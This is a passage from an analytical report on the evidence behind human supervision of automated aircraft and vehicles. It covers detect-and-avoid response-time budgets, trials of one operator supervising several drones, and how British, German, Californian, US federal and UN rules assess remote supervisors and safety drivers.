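| 4 | The draft standard's minimum display, on a separate screen or on the main map | 19 seconds | 3–4% |

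The alerts also changed between simulations, so the fall from 44% to 4% is not a fair measure of the improvement in displays. The comparison within the third simulation is more reliable. Pilots who saw only traffic information lost well clear in 9% of encounters, and the only near mid-air collision happened with that display. When coloured bands showed safe and unsafe directions, pilots never lost well clear, and the difference was statistically significant. RTCA's committee made guidance bands part of the draft minimum standard.

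The third simulation also supplied the response times. Pilots took about 15 seconds to respond to an urgent warning, when they could manoeuvre first and tell air traffic control afterwards. They took about 25 seconds when they had time to coordinate first, so NASA put the cost of coordination at about 10 seconds. With roughly 30 seconds for the aircraft to manoeuvre, the full budget is:

15 (pilot) + 10 (air traffic control) + 30 (manoeuvre) = 55 seconds

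The radar's detection range is the clearest case of trials with people producing a number that equipment has to meet. The draft standard's first alert that calls for action comes, on average, 55 seconds before the loss of well clear. Adding the 35-second buffer gives about 90 seconds before the closest approach, and the committee calculated from this that the radar must detect traffic roughly 6 to 8 nautical miles away. If pilots had needed 10 seconds longer, the radar would have had to detect traffic nearly a mile further away at the same closing speeds. RTCA published the standard in May 2017, and four months later the FAA issued an equipment approval order that refers to it for the required performance.

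The standard's urgent warning comes only 25 seconds before the loss of well clear. After a typical response, about 10 seconds remain for a manoeuvre that is allotted 30 in the full time budget, so the warning is a last chance and some pilots will still lose well clear. In *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, Fern (2016) argued for including it anyway. Average times to the first command were 8 to 10 seconds after an urgent warning, depending on the display, and 18 to 27 seconds after the less urgent alert. In an earlier simulation without this warning, the averages were 10 to 16 seconds. The displays differed between the two simulations, so the warning may not account for the whole difference. Alerting everyone much earlier would lead pilots to make more unnecessary manoeuvres.

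The number's main weakness is that it comes from averages. If a pilot takes 25 seconds instead of 15 and then spends 10 seconds on the radio, only 20 remain for a 30-second manoeuvre. The simulations also timed only responses to alerts by pilots who each had one aircraft, so the 15 seconds does not apply to traffic that the system misses or to a supervisor of six drones.

Measuring response time also misses some failures. In simulations of an early version of ACAS Xu, an avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, some pilots failed to stay well clear of other aircraft because they chose a poor manoeuvre or returned to their route too soon. Developers then test such systems on large sets of computer-generated encounters, with a mathematical model in place of the pilot. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid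 systems*, examine how strongly the results depend on that model. If the simulated pilot always responds after 15 seconds with the right manoeuvre, even millions of encounters will not show what happens when a real pilot turns the wrong way.

In Flight Test 6, NASA (2020) used a Tigershark, an unmanned aircraft with a 22-foot wingspan, to check whether the simulator results also held in flight. The pilots being tested responded to scripted encounters during a simulated mission, while the team recorded their response times and the separation between aircraft. Real sensors and links can produce late or unstable alerts that a simulator leaves out. But scripted encounters, like other staged hazards, happen far more often than real ones, so pilots may respond faster than they would in service.

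### Qualifying software as if it were a pilot

All of these methods rely on a person to deal with whatever the tests did not cover. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) starts from how the US Navy divides this responsibility. Engineers certify that an aircraft is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. The pilot qualifies through training, flying hours and, for a helicopter commander, an oral board. Pilots are not tested in every possible emergency, so a commanding officer then decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement in unplanned situations.

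Some researchers have suggested that autonomous software should qualify in a similar way, by showing that it can perform as a pilot would. Costello breaks one task, landing a helicopter on unprepared ground, into the checks a pilot makes. The software may make its own decisions as long as the size and slope of the landing site, the wind and other conditions stay within set limits. When it reaches a limit, it must return to known, predictable behaviour. Flight tests can then support widening the limits gradually, much as a new pilot takes on harder missions.

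Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, applied the Navy's existing test methods to data from a UH-1 helicopter that chose its own landing sites with a safety pilot on board. The software looked for a clear circle 10 metres across, with another 10 metres to the nearest obstacle, and kept checking during the approach. Testers drove a golf cart into one landing zone to see whether the helicopter would break off its approach. The helicopter could complete the mission under controlled conditions, but it lacked a pilot's judgement when it met kinds of obstacle that its designers had not anticipated, several malfunctions at once or changing conditions.

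The main objection to the analogy is that a hundred good landings by software are strong evidence only about similar landings. A commanding officer who has watched a pilot make a hundred good decisions can reasonably expect good judgement in a new situation, because people bring a lifetime of general knowledge to the cockpit. Human judgement can still falter, as it did when the Boeing 747 pilots struggled with unfamiliar versions of familiar emergencies. But examiners have a century of experience with how pilots fail, and much less with how a particular program will fail.

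Limits on the software reduce the problem but do not remove it. A limit on slope or wind works if the sensors measure them correctly, but no simple limit covers an obstacle of a kind nobody thought of. The software also has to detect that it is outside its limits before it can respond. The helicopter data are several years old, and current AI systems may well recognise far more. The authority would still have to find out where a more capable system's judgement fails, and after every major software update it would have to ask whether the system is still the same "pilot". Until there is a good answer, a supervisor has to cover the unforeseen cases, and a trial of that supervisor needs to include some situations that the software's designers did not plan for.

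## Trials of one operator supervising several drones

Trials of one person supervising several drones have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In one, an operator could manage six security drones but responded too slowly when three of them met other aircraft at once. In another, pilots showed no sign of overload with an average of 76 delivery drones in the air. NASA researchers doubted that their operators could go from four aircraft to ten without a new display. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the supervisor had to do for each drone.

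### Six security drones

*Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes an FAA-funded project in 2023 that went from a desk calculation to simulation and then to real flights. The consultancy Anzen Unmanned worked with Asylon, whose drones patrol warehouses and similar sites. One remote operator in Asylon's control centre in Pennsylvania oversaw up to six drones, each at a different site. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, returned to base if they lost their data link or ran low on battery, and descended if they picked up the broadcast position of a nearby crewed aircraft. The operator watched for air traffic, bad weather and security incidents on the ground, and could take control at any time. Six monitors showed each drone's video, map and weather in its own strip.

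The team worked out the limit of six drones from a timeline of the operator's tasks. It divided the work into tasks that a person has to do one at a time, then estimated how long each takes and how soon the operator must repeat it. Starting with one drone, it added more to the timeline and found that with more than six, some checks would come too late. When a drone descends to avoid an aircraft, for example, the operator has to look at it for two seconds in every ten. Two descending drones take up four seconds in every ten, and three take up six, leaving only the remaining time for the other drones. The team considered three descending at once too rare to plan for. Ljungren warns that the limit would change with a different mission or level of automation.

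In May 2023, seven operators tried the arrangement in 52 simulated test cases, with up to six drones. The team introduced 14 kinds of problem, including failed monitors, lost internet connections and approaching aircraft, and observed no potential safety issues. This is reassuring, but it is the project team's own judgement, and a success rate for each kind of hazard would be much more informative.

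Flight tests followed at the end of June. Over five days, two operators completed 17 scenarios with 87 flights, 47 real and 40 simulated. At most three real drones flew at once, two at Griffiss airport in Rome, New York, and one beside Asylon's headquarters. Simulated drones made up the rest of the fleet, which was a sensible way to limit the risk, and the operators used the same screens for both. But nobody tested the 1:6 ratio with six real drones, whose links and sensors could have failed in ways the simulator did not reproduce.

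The ratio also understates the staffing. A second person in the control centre could take over drones, and safety pilots worked at the flying sites, for a crew of up to eight. During one security incident, the operator handed the affected drone to the second person and kept the other five. Twice, safety pilots spotted an aircraft approaching Griffiss that the automatic system could not reliably detect, and warned the operator. Those two cases therefore don't show that a remote operator could manage safely with nobody on site.

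The crew filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after the test flights. The median score was 23 out of 100, compared with about 52 for air traffic control and 48 for piloting in a survey of earlier studies. The median understates the operators' workload because it also includes ratings from the second person and the safety pilots, who were sometimes bored. The highest score, 87, came from supervising six drones while unplanned traffic set off alerts at three sites.

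The first operator had about 600 hours of experience beyond visual line of sight and the second had about 35, but the first reported a higher workload. Ljungren suggests that the second operator's military drone service and 10,000 hours of video games may have helped. The trial had only two operators, so it cannot show whether any of this experience affected their workload.

The response times are more useful than the ratings. The team compared them with the maximum times in its timetable:

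| Response | Limit | Events | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic alert to start of avoidance | 9 seconds | 10 | 3.9 seconds | 24.7 seconds |
| Start of avoidance to end of manoeuvre | 24 seconds | 8 | 19.6 seconds | 22.6 seconds |
| Lost link to start of return | 7 seconds | 2 | 28.2 seconds | 49.4 seconds |
| Low-battery alert to start of return | 2 seconds | 2 | 1.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
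| Lost radar to start of return | 9 seconds | 1 | 6.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The nine-second limit allows five seconds to process the alert, two to order the descent and two for the drone to start descending. It can be this short because the operator always gives the same order and does not have to choose between manoeuvres. The 3.9-second average does not reliably measure human speed, since the drones began some descents by themselves. Even if a person had made all ten responses, one late response in ten would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The 49.4 seconds for a lost link may reflect a recording problem, because the team had to time that event from the crew's conversation and the operator was busy talking to someone else.

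The slowest response to traffic came when the operator already had two avoidance manoeuvres in progress, and it was about 16 seconds over the limit. An aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second would cover almost 800 metres in that time, but the drone still stayed well clear of the other aircraft. Ljungren concludes that the third alert exceeded the operator's capacity, but argues that three simultaneous alerts would be extremely unlikely in normal service, with sites far apart and at least five miles from any airport.

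That argument is sound if crewed aircraft rarely fly near the sites. If each of six sites has a crewed aircraft in range 1% of the time, independently of the others, three or more sites will have one at the same time for a total of about half a second in an eight-hour shift. At 10%, the total is nearly eight minutes. The company therefore needs to measure the traffic at its sites before it relies on the 1:6 ratio. Spreading the sites out also does not protect against shared mistakes. One of the two earlier alerts came from a setting that made the system warn too readily, and a company could easily load the same setting onto every drone.

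Interviews and observations revealed problems that the response times do not capture. Alarms sounded so often during routine checks that they distracted the crew and could have led them to ignore real ones. On a few occasions, the operator did not notice that a drone had switched to returning home. The second person in the control centre, who had little to do for long periods, became complacent and reacted more slowly when something went wrong. After the tests, the project added a requirement that operators be able to silence an alarm without silencing new ones.

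### Dozens of delivery drones

In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested much larger fleets in a simulator. Oregon State University ran the study with Wing, a drone delivery company. Six working Wing pilots supervised simulated deliveries across a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth, using Wing's own interface and a live map of real crewed aircraft.

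Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, about 30 drones were in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 bases. In the second, an average of 76 drones were in the air, with a peak of 96, flying from 24 bases. Each session had six ten-minute parts, always in the same order. Three were routine, one included a simulated encounter with a crewed aircraft, another included two such encounters, and the last had bad weather.

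The pilots wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 20 to 59 counted as normal. Pilots also rated their own workload and answered questions that tested their awareness.

| | 10 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, fewer drones | 24 bases, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
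| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Adams and colleagues say these results "debunk the traditional theory" that pilots perform worse with more drones. They argue that the theory came from research on ground robots in the early 2010s and does not suit highly automated aircraft. Wing's drones plan and fly their deliveries and handle most unexpected events without help. The pilot can essentially only pause new departures or order drones to land immediately, and the trial left out the landing order. The number of drones should therefore matter less than other demands on the pilot, such as the size and layout of the area.

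The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Pilots spent 71% of their time looking at the four displays on the map of crewed aircraft, and only 24% on the delivery interface. A pilot mainly watching for crewed aircraft has roughly the same amount to watch whether 30 or 80 drones are flying.

The results also cast doubt on a standard way of predicting workload. Before analysing the pilots' data, the team adapted a modelling tool called IMPRINT Pro, which normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra aircraft. The team replaced this with a formula in which each additional drone adds less than the one before:

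workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln N)

Here a is the workload from one drone and N is the number of drones. Going from 29 drones to 76 should raise workload by about 18%. The model predicted average workloads of 78 with the smaller fleets and 92 with the larger one, both overload. The sensors showed neither overload nor an 18% rise. The two scales may not be equivalent, since some predictions reached 119 and the sensor scale stops at 100, but the model clearly did not describe this job well.

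### Why equal workload does not settle the question

The main weakness is that every pilot supervised the larger fleet second, after they had practised for an hour and learned what kinds of event to expect. Many said the first session had felt harder because they were unsure what was coming. Their own ratings were lower with 76 drones than with about 30, which is more plausibly an effect of practice than of adding drones.

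Practice could have hidden a substantial effect of adding drones. Among the pilots who began with 24 bases, the sensor estimate fell by almost ten points between the first and third routine parts of a single session. If 46 extra drones had added five points and practice had removed five, the averages would have matched those observed.

With six people, a simple comparison of two sessions has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about 1.4 times its standard deviation, so it would often miss smaller changes. The trial also had no non-inferiority margin, so it cannot show that workload was effectively equal. The larger fleet averaged 90 drones in the first week of the study and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

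The summary's claim of no significant differences in overall workload also conflicts with the detailed results. In the part with two crewed aircraft, workload rose significantly with the number of drones, mostly in the later minutes. The rise was small, and workload stayed far below overload. The statistical significance of the rise is uncertain because the analysis used readings only a second apart, which are closely related.

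The pilots had little to do, which is a bigger problem for a safety claim. Adams and colleagues designed the aircraft encounters so that pilots would not need to pause departures. The trial therefore cannot show how often a pilot would miss an aircraft that did require action. Most of the awareness questions were also easy. Two of the three in each part asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operation to change soon. Outside the weather part, the correct answer to these was always "No", so someone who ignored the screens and said "No" each time would have got all ten right.

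The weather change was the only event that required the pilot to act, and many pilots were slow to do so. In the first session, the wind speed in a line of coded text rose from 12 to 22 knots, which meant the pilot should stop deliveries for the rest of the hour. More than two minutes later, four of the six pilots answered a question incorrectly because they had not noticed the change or not acted on it. Three were still wrong three and a half minutes after that. Most did better in the second session, when they knew to expect a change. These misses show that a pilot with a comfortable workload can miss something important, but they are not evidence that more drones cause more errors, because they happened with the smaller fleets.

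The trial also left out problems with individual drones, such as a damaged propeller or a lost link, which should become more frequent as the fleet grows. Even if pilots miss the same share of hazards at both ratios, a missed storm endangers more aircraft when 76 are flying than when 30 are.

Still, when drones fly themselves and the pilot controls departures for the whole fleet at once, doubling the number in the air probably adds little to routine workload. Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to study factors they expected to make the job harder, including a larger area, more closely spaced drones and more varied geography. That phase would be a much stronger test if it reversed the order of sessions for half the pilots and staged encounters that require a pause.

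### Models and mock-ups

Two years earlier, Adams led A26, a project for the FAA that came closer to the traditional view. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), from the university consortium ASSURE, identifies the number of drones as one of the main causes of the supervisor's workload. The project combined a review of earlier research with computer models. The team had planned to test people in a simulator but dropped that task in 2021 to make room for more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available.

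In the delivery model, one person supervised up to 100 drones. The team ran it 8,875 times for routine flights, varying the length of shifts and breaks, the maximum number of drones and how many took off together. Shift length made no significant difference to workload. The number of drones and the number taking off together had the largest effects, but many of these effects were too small to matter in practice.

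These results are weak evidence that supervising more drones increases workload, because that assumption was built into the model. Its designers had found no suitable measurements from real supervisors, so they borrowed a formula from research on visual search in which workload rises with the number of objects. Running the model thousands of times shows what follows from the assumption but cannot test it. The finding about shifts is limited in a similar way. The model did not make simulated operators perform worse over time, so it could not show the loss of vigilance that makes long shifts risky.

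Supervisors' workload rose when they had to deal with a drone that had lost its link, but barely changed when they handed the drone to a specialist in unexpected events. An emergency in the airspace could even reduce workload, because grounding drones left fewer to watch.

Industry experts estimated that each drone would have about one unexpected event a week and would handle most of these itself. If a supervisor's 100 drones each flew 50 hours a week, there would be about two events an hour. The supervisor's workload would depend heavily on how many of those events needed a person and who dealt with them.

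ASSURE also modelled mind-wandering by reducing workload by 10% and making each scan of the drones take up to 50% longer. These figures are assumptions, but they illustrate a problem with treating low workload as a sign of safety, since an inattentive supervisor may have a lower workload than an attentive one.

In a second model, a supervisor near a wildfire directed up to 11 drones that lit controlled fires along a ridge and monitored their spread. The supervisor also had to coordinate with a ground team and adjust the drones' tasks. The model often predicted overload with only four drones. The team's field experience suggested that the predicted workload was too high, but the contrast with the delivery model makes sense because the fire drones needed far more direction.

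NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia also raised concerns about going beyond four aircraft. According to Aerospace America, the magazine of a US aerospace engineers' society, its researchers first flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor. They then had operators supervise several aircraft in simulation and comment on the display. Finally, they showed operators still images of how the display would look with ten vehicles.

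Operators said that supervising ten vehicles would greatly reduce their attention across the display, and that they could not watch several vehicles at once and would need automation to do the routine work. The researchers concluded that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. One attendee at their conference presentation understood them to mean that any number above four would be a problem.

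This is reasonable evidence that operators found that particular display crowded, but it does not establish four as a safe maximum. The operators judged still pictures, so the study could not test whether they would miss hazards or respond late. The researchers did not claim to have found a general limit. Michael Politowicz, one of them, told the magazine that the answer depends on "What are you asking the operator to do?"

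### What each drone asks of the supervisor

Communication is a clear example of work that grows with the number of aircraft, and it may help explain why the NASA air-taxi pilots rated their workload so much higher with 12 aircraft than with four. A northbound flight from San Jose to San Francisco required seven radio calls to four control towers. In the model by Saephan and Sadler, each aircraft generated about 17 calls an hour, or roughly four minutes of talking.

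Pilots could save little time by speaking faster. The average call took 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with 12. Pilots often used the wrong call sign or radio frequency, even with four aircraft.

The Asylon crews also named communication as their most common difficulty. The operator had to run checklists and discuss traffic with up to six safety pilots during what Ljungren calls an "intense 45-minute window". Wing's pilots did not have to speak to anyone at the bases during the trial, though they normally do. Wing's trial, which had the most drones and the lowest workload, therefore left out one of the demands most likely to grow with the fleet.

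The experiments do not prove that communication alone causes the workload. In the air-taxi study, the pilots with 12 aircraft had more calls to make and more aircraft to follow. Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess modelled other demands on a pilot supervising a large fleet of delivery drones over a city. The number of drones had a small effect on predicted workload, and other cognitive and visual demands appeared to explain most of the changes. This agrees with the Wing results but is not independent confirmation, since Bhagat Smith and Burgess also worked on that study and both came from Oregon State.

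A supervisor does some work for the whole fleet and some for each drone. Suppose watching the weather and airspace takes 20% of a supervisor's time, regardless of fleet size. If each drone adds another 0.1%, going from 30 drones to 80 raises the total from 23% to 28%, which a trial with six pilots could easily miss. If each aircraft adds 7%, as the air taxis' radio calls did, going from four to 12 raises the total from 48% to 104%, more than one supervisor can handle.

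The two sides of the dispute are partly describing different jobs. The number of drones per operator can be a good guide to workload if every drone needs its own calls, video checks or instructions, but it is a poor guide if the drones can fly without routine help. Even then, a larger fleet will produce more of the exceptions that need a person.

A trial could separate the effects of drone numbers and requests for help by having each supervisor work with 10 drones and with 40, at both two and eight requests an hour, in varied order. If supervisors miss more hazards when requests increase but not when drones are added, an operating limit should focus on requests. If they also miss more with 40 drones at the same request rate, the limit needs to cover the number of drones too.

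| Study | Setting | Automation | Ratio | Events | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ljungren, simulation | Security patrols from a real control centre | Drones fly set routes and start many emergency actions | Up to 1:6 | 14 kinds of problem | 7 operators, 52 test cases | No potential safety issues observed |
| Ljungren, flight tests | Up to three real drones, plus simulated ones | Same | Up to 1:6 | Planned faults and unplanned air traffic | 2 operators, 87 flights (47 real) | One of ten traffic responses was late, during a third simultaneous alert |
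| Adams and colleagues | Delivery simulator with live air traffic | Drones make deliveries; pilot can pause departures | About 1:30 and 1:76 | Crewed aircraft and bad weather | 6 working pilots | Similar workload; four pilots slow to act on weather in the first session |
| ASSURE | Computer models of delivery and wildfire work | High for delivery; more direction needed at fires | Up to 1:100 and 1:11 | Lost link, airspace emergency and collision, for delivery only | No human participants | Number raised workload, often only slightly |
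| NASA Langley, in Aerospace America | Simulation and still pictures of a display | Operators wanted more automation of routine work | Pictures showed 1:10 | Not reported | Not reported | Operators expected ten vehicles to reduce their attention |
| Air-taxi experiment used by Saephan and Sadler | Simulated flights around San Francisco Bay | Pilot handles communication with air traffic control | 1:4 and 1:12 | Routine clearances and reports | 12 pilots | Workload near the maximum with 12 |
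| Giolando and colleagues | Computer model of city deliveries | High | Large fleet | Various scenarios | No human participants | Number had a small effect; other demands mattered more |

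## How road authorities use trial results

The main road rules in Britain, Germany and the United States do not require a company to show how often its supervisors catch hazards, and neither do the United Nations vehicle regulations that many countries share. Authorities mostly ask for descriptions of supervisors' training, duties and working hours. Companies usually present these in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that they have identified and controlled the risks.

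| Rules | Evidence about the supervisor | Who assesses it | Success rate required | Publication | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British trials with a safety driver | Description of training, hours and duties | The company; no permit needed | None | Shortened safety case recommended | Company records the version and tests it before road use |
| British driverless pilots | Documents, then a practical assessment | Government agencies | None | Incident reports go to the agencies | Company gives notice of specified changes in advance |
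| UN rules on driver assistance and automated driving | Mainly how the vehicle monitors, warns and hands over to the driver | National approval authority | None | Reports go to the authority | Authority decides whether the approval still holds |
| Germany | Qualifications and duties | Federal and state authorities | None | Operating data go to the federal authority | Changes to the approved driving function go back to the authority |
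| California | Testing with a safety driver, then a safety case | State motor vehicle department | None, but a minimum test mileage | Failure reports go to the department | Department must approve wider operating conditions |
| US federal rules | None before sale | Manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | None | Regulator publishes crash reports | No prior approval; recall if there is a safety defect |

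### British trials and pilots

A company can test an automated car on British roads without a permit, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*. The car must be roadworthy and insured, and a safety driver must be ready to take control, on board or remotely. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) recommends training for hazardous situations, procedures to prevent fatigue and a way of monitoring safety drivers' situation awareness. It also suggests that companies consider how to measure safety drivers' performance, but lets them choose the measure and the pass mark. The government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety-driver requirements, according to the update history in the department's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

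Since the company needs no permit, its safety case mainly helps it persuade others. TRL's *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials* advises that landowners have to give permission and that insurers are likely to review safety-driver training before covering a trial. Following the code may also help in court, although it does not protect a company from liability.

The code recommends recording the time of every intervention, along with sensor data on nearby road users. An investigator could use the sensor data to find hazards that the safety driver missed, but no one is required to count them. The 2026 edition of BSI's British standard *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* covers evidence that a safety driver on board can override the automation in an emergency. That evidence is necessary but not sufficient, since some drivers in the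 Gothenburg experiments crashed even though their brakes worked.

The Law Commission (2023), which advises the government on law reform, found that British law does not expressly require a driver to be inside the vehicle and that nothing in it completely prevents remote driving. Under the 2023 code, a company running a remote-controlled trial must satisfy itself that the arrangement is as safe as having a driver on board. This is a non-inferiority test, but the code sets no margin for how much less safe the arrangement could be and still pass, and the company itself judges the result.

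Driverless services face a stricter process. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (March 2026), government agencies audit the company's processes, assess its safety case and run spot checks of the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on roads. They also review documents about remote assistance and hold a practical assessment. The company must show that remote assistants only give advice and that it has plans for slow or broken connections. It must also supply evidence on training, working hours and fatigue.

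Of all these rules, the pilot scheme comes closest to testing a supervisor. But it doesn't specify how many questions an assistant must answer or set a maximum error rate. An assessor who watched an assistant answer ten questions correctly could rule out only error rates above about 26%.

A successful applicant gets an exemption from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. It must report serious incidents within 24 hours and can lose the exemption if it breaks the conditions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), a passenger service also needs a permit, which can last up to five years, but permits for the first pilots will last only about 12 to 18 months. Short first permits are sensible because the agencies can review months of real incidents before renewing them.

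The permit scheme opened on 15 May 2026, but Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even its first stage in London by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary private hire rules instead. A licensed driver sits at the wheel and is legally responsible for the whole journey. The company trains these drivers, but a private hire licence is evidence that someone is fit for ordinary driving work, which differs from watching a car that rarely needs help.

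Driverless taxis in London will also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that safety evidence from US cities would carry over to London's complex roads. The same doubt applies to trials of supervisors. An assistant who interprets junctions in Phoenix almost perfectly may do noticeably worse with London's bus lanes and temporary signs, so a company should at least repeat part of its trial with local scenes.

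### British rules still being written

The remaining provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are due to take effect in late 2027. In June 2026 the government published draft safety principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), that would require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft turns this standard into behaviours that an authority can test, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. British agencies have already adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

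There is no equivalent benchmark for the people who supervise these vehicles. The draft principles also leave out the moment when a car hands control back to the person inside, which other rules are supposed to cover.

Many of those British rules are still undecided, so field trials could influence them. In the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the government asked what should determine how many vehicles a remote assistant may support at once, what training and working hours to require, and when a software change should need a new authorisation. It also asked for evidence on how safely people resume driving after doing something else. A trial that varied the number of vehicles and the rate of requests separately would help answer the question about vehicle numbers.

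### The United Nations regulations

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. When the system signals the driver to take over, it must allow at least ten seconds before it starts to bring the car to a safe stop. The draft of a newer regulation, on automated driving systems in general, set no minimum. The Department for Transport explains that the draft left manufacturers to justify the period they chose in the safety case.

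The ten-second requirement applies to the car, which can meet it even if many drivers need longer. Suppose a trial finds that half of drivers are ready within six seconds and 95% within 14. A fair number would still not be ready when the car began to stop after ten seconds. A careful manufacturer could use this trial to justify a 14-second period, while a less careful one could justify seven seconds by testing only alert young volunteers.

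Countries adopted the newer regulation in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported that it would take effect about a month after adoption, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible because the treaty behind these regulations gives countries six months to object.

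The UN regulation requires a safety case, a safety management system, and monitoring once vehicles are on the road. It focuses on the vehicle and its manufacturer. The British pilot scheme uses the regulation to guide its assessment of the driving system, but takes its standards for remote assistance from other sources.

Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance and took effect on 22 September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to let cars stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads, at up to 130 km/h. A larger set of amendments went forward for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the larger set's stronger driver monitoring but worried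 that its hands-off provisions might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

In the Gothenburg trial, holding the wheel did not clearly reduce crashes. A camera that monitors drivers' gaze would not have solved the problem either, because nearly all the drivers who crashed were watching the road. An approval test for these systems would need to put ordinary drivers at the wheel and include a surprise hazard that the car ignores.

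### Germany, California and the US government

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, on condition that each has a "technical supervisor", who does not watch it continuously. If the vehicle cannot continue within its rules, it stops in a safe place and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also be able to shut the vehicle down. The implementing rules of 2022 require supervisors to have technical qualifications. These may help them understand a fault, but don't show how often they would approve a bad manoeuvre at the end of a shift. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under a five-year trial ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

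California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. Rules approved on 28 April 2026 require 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Companies must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The state's motor vehicle department will evaluate the content and may bring in outside experts, according to *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026).

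The mileage requirement is easy to check but a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above about one crash per 17,000 miles. RAND's figure for reported injuries was 3.9 million miles, 78 times as many. A company can also meet the requirement by driving on easy roads.

The safety-driver stage could still produce useful evidence about supervision. If a car needs help once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles would include about 50 real hazards. If the safety drivers handled all 50, the company could rule out failure rates above about 6%, before any correction for clustering. But it would have to search its recordings for hazards the drivers missed, which the mileage rule does not require. The result would also apply only to safety drivers. At the next stage, the car has no safety driver on board and remote assistants take over part of the job,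 so the company needs a new trial for them.

The US government has no equivalent series of approval steps. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles before sale and relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. The United States endorsed the new UN rules in June 2026, but that does not by itself change federal law.

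Recalls are a poor way to correct mistakes in human supervision. A month after Waymo's school-bus recall, a remote assistant in Austin gave a wrong answer. A software update cannot retrain assistants, and a recall does not require anyone to measure how often they make that mistake.

### Safety case or fixed test

A safety case suits supervision because supervisors' jobs differ so much. A fixed test for a remote assistant who answers a parked robotaxi's queries would make little sense for someone driving a truck remotely. A company writing a safety case must identify which hazards matter in its own operation and what the supervisor must do about each. It can also present new kinds of evidence without waiting years for the authority to rewrite a test.

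But the company chooses the claims, the hazards and the evidence. It can describe its training at length and leave out a trial that went badly. It can claim that supervisors respond "promptly" without defining the word. Mistakes are also harder to find in a very long document. If 10 of its 100 claims are false and the authority checks five at random, it has a 58% chance of finding none of the false ones.

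The results of a fixed test are much harder to dispute. Every company faces the same hazards and the same pass mark, so the authority can compare results, and a company cannot redefine success after seeing its score. Small companies may also prefer a fixed test, because they know what they have to do and don't need a department of safety specialists to argue their case.

Companies can weaken the test by training for it. Suppose supervisors catch 95% of hazards they have rehearsed and 60% of those they have not. They will score about 95% if the test uses only hazards from a published list, but will catch only about 78% in service if half the hazards there are unrehearsed. A company can also send its best staff or retake the test until it passes. Even if a company does none of this, the test goes out of date when the work changes as much as it did for Motional's remote assistants.

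Publishing trial results would make both kinds of cheating harder, but companies have little obligation to do so. Britain recommends that they publish a shortened safety case for a trial, which can omit every missed hazard. Waymo and May Mobility withheld data on their assistants' errors as confidential. Companies can fairly object that raw counts mislead, as California's disengagement reports did, and that publishing failures punishes whoever stages the hardest hazards. Both problems would be much smaller if the authority set the hazards and every company reported the same figures: events scheduled, events handled correctly in time, and supervisors tested.

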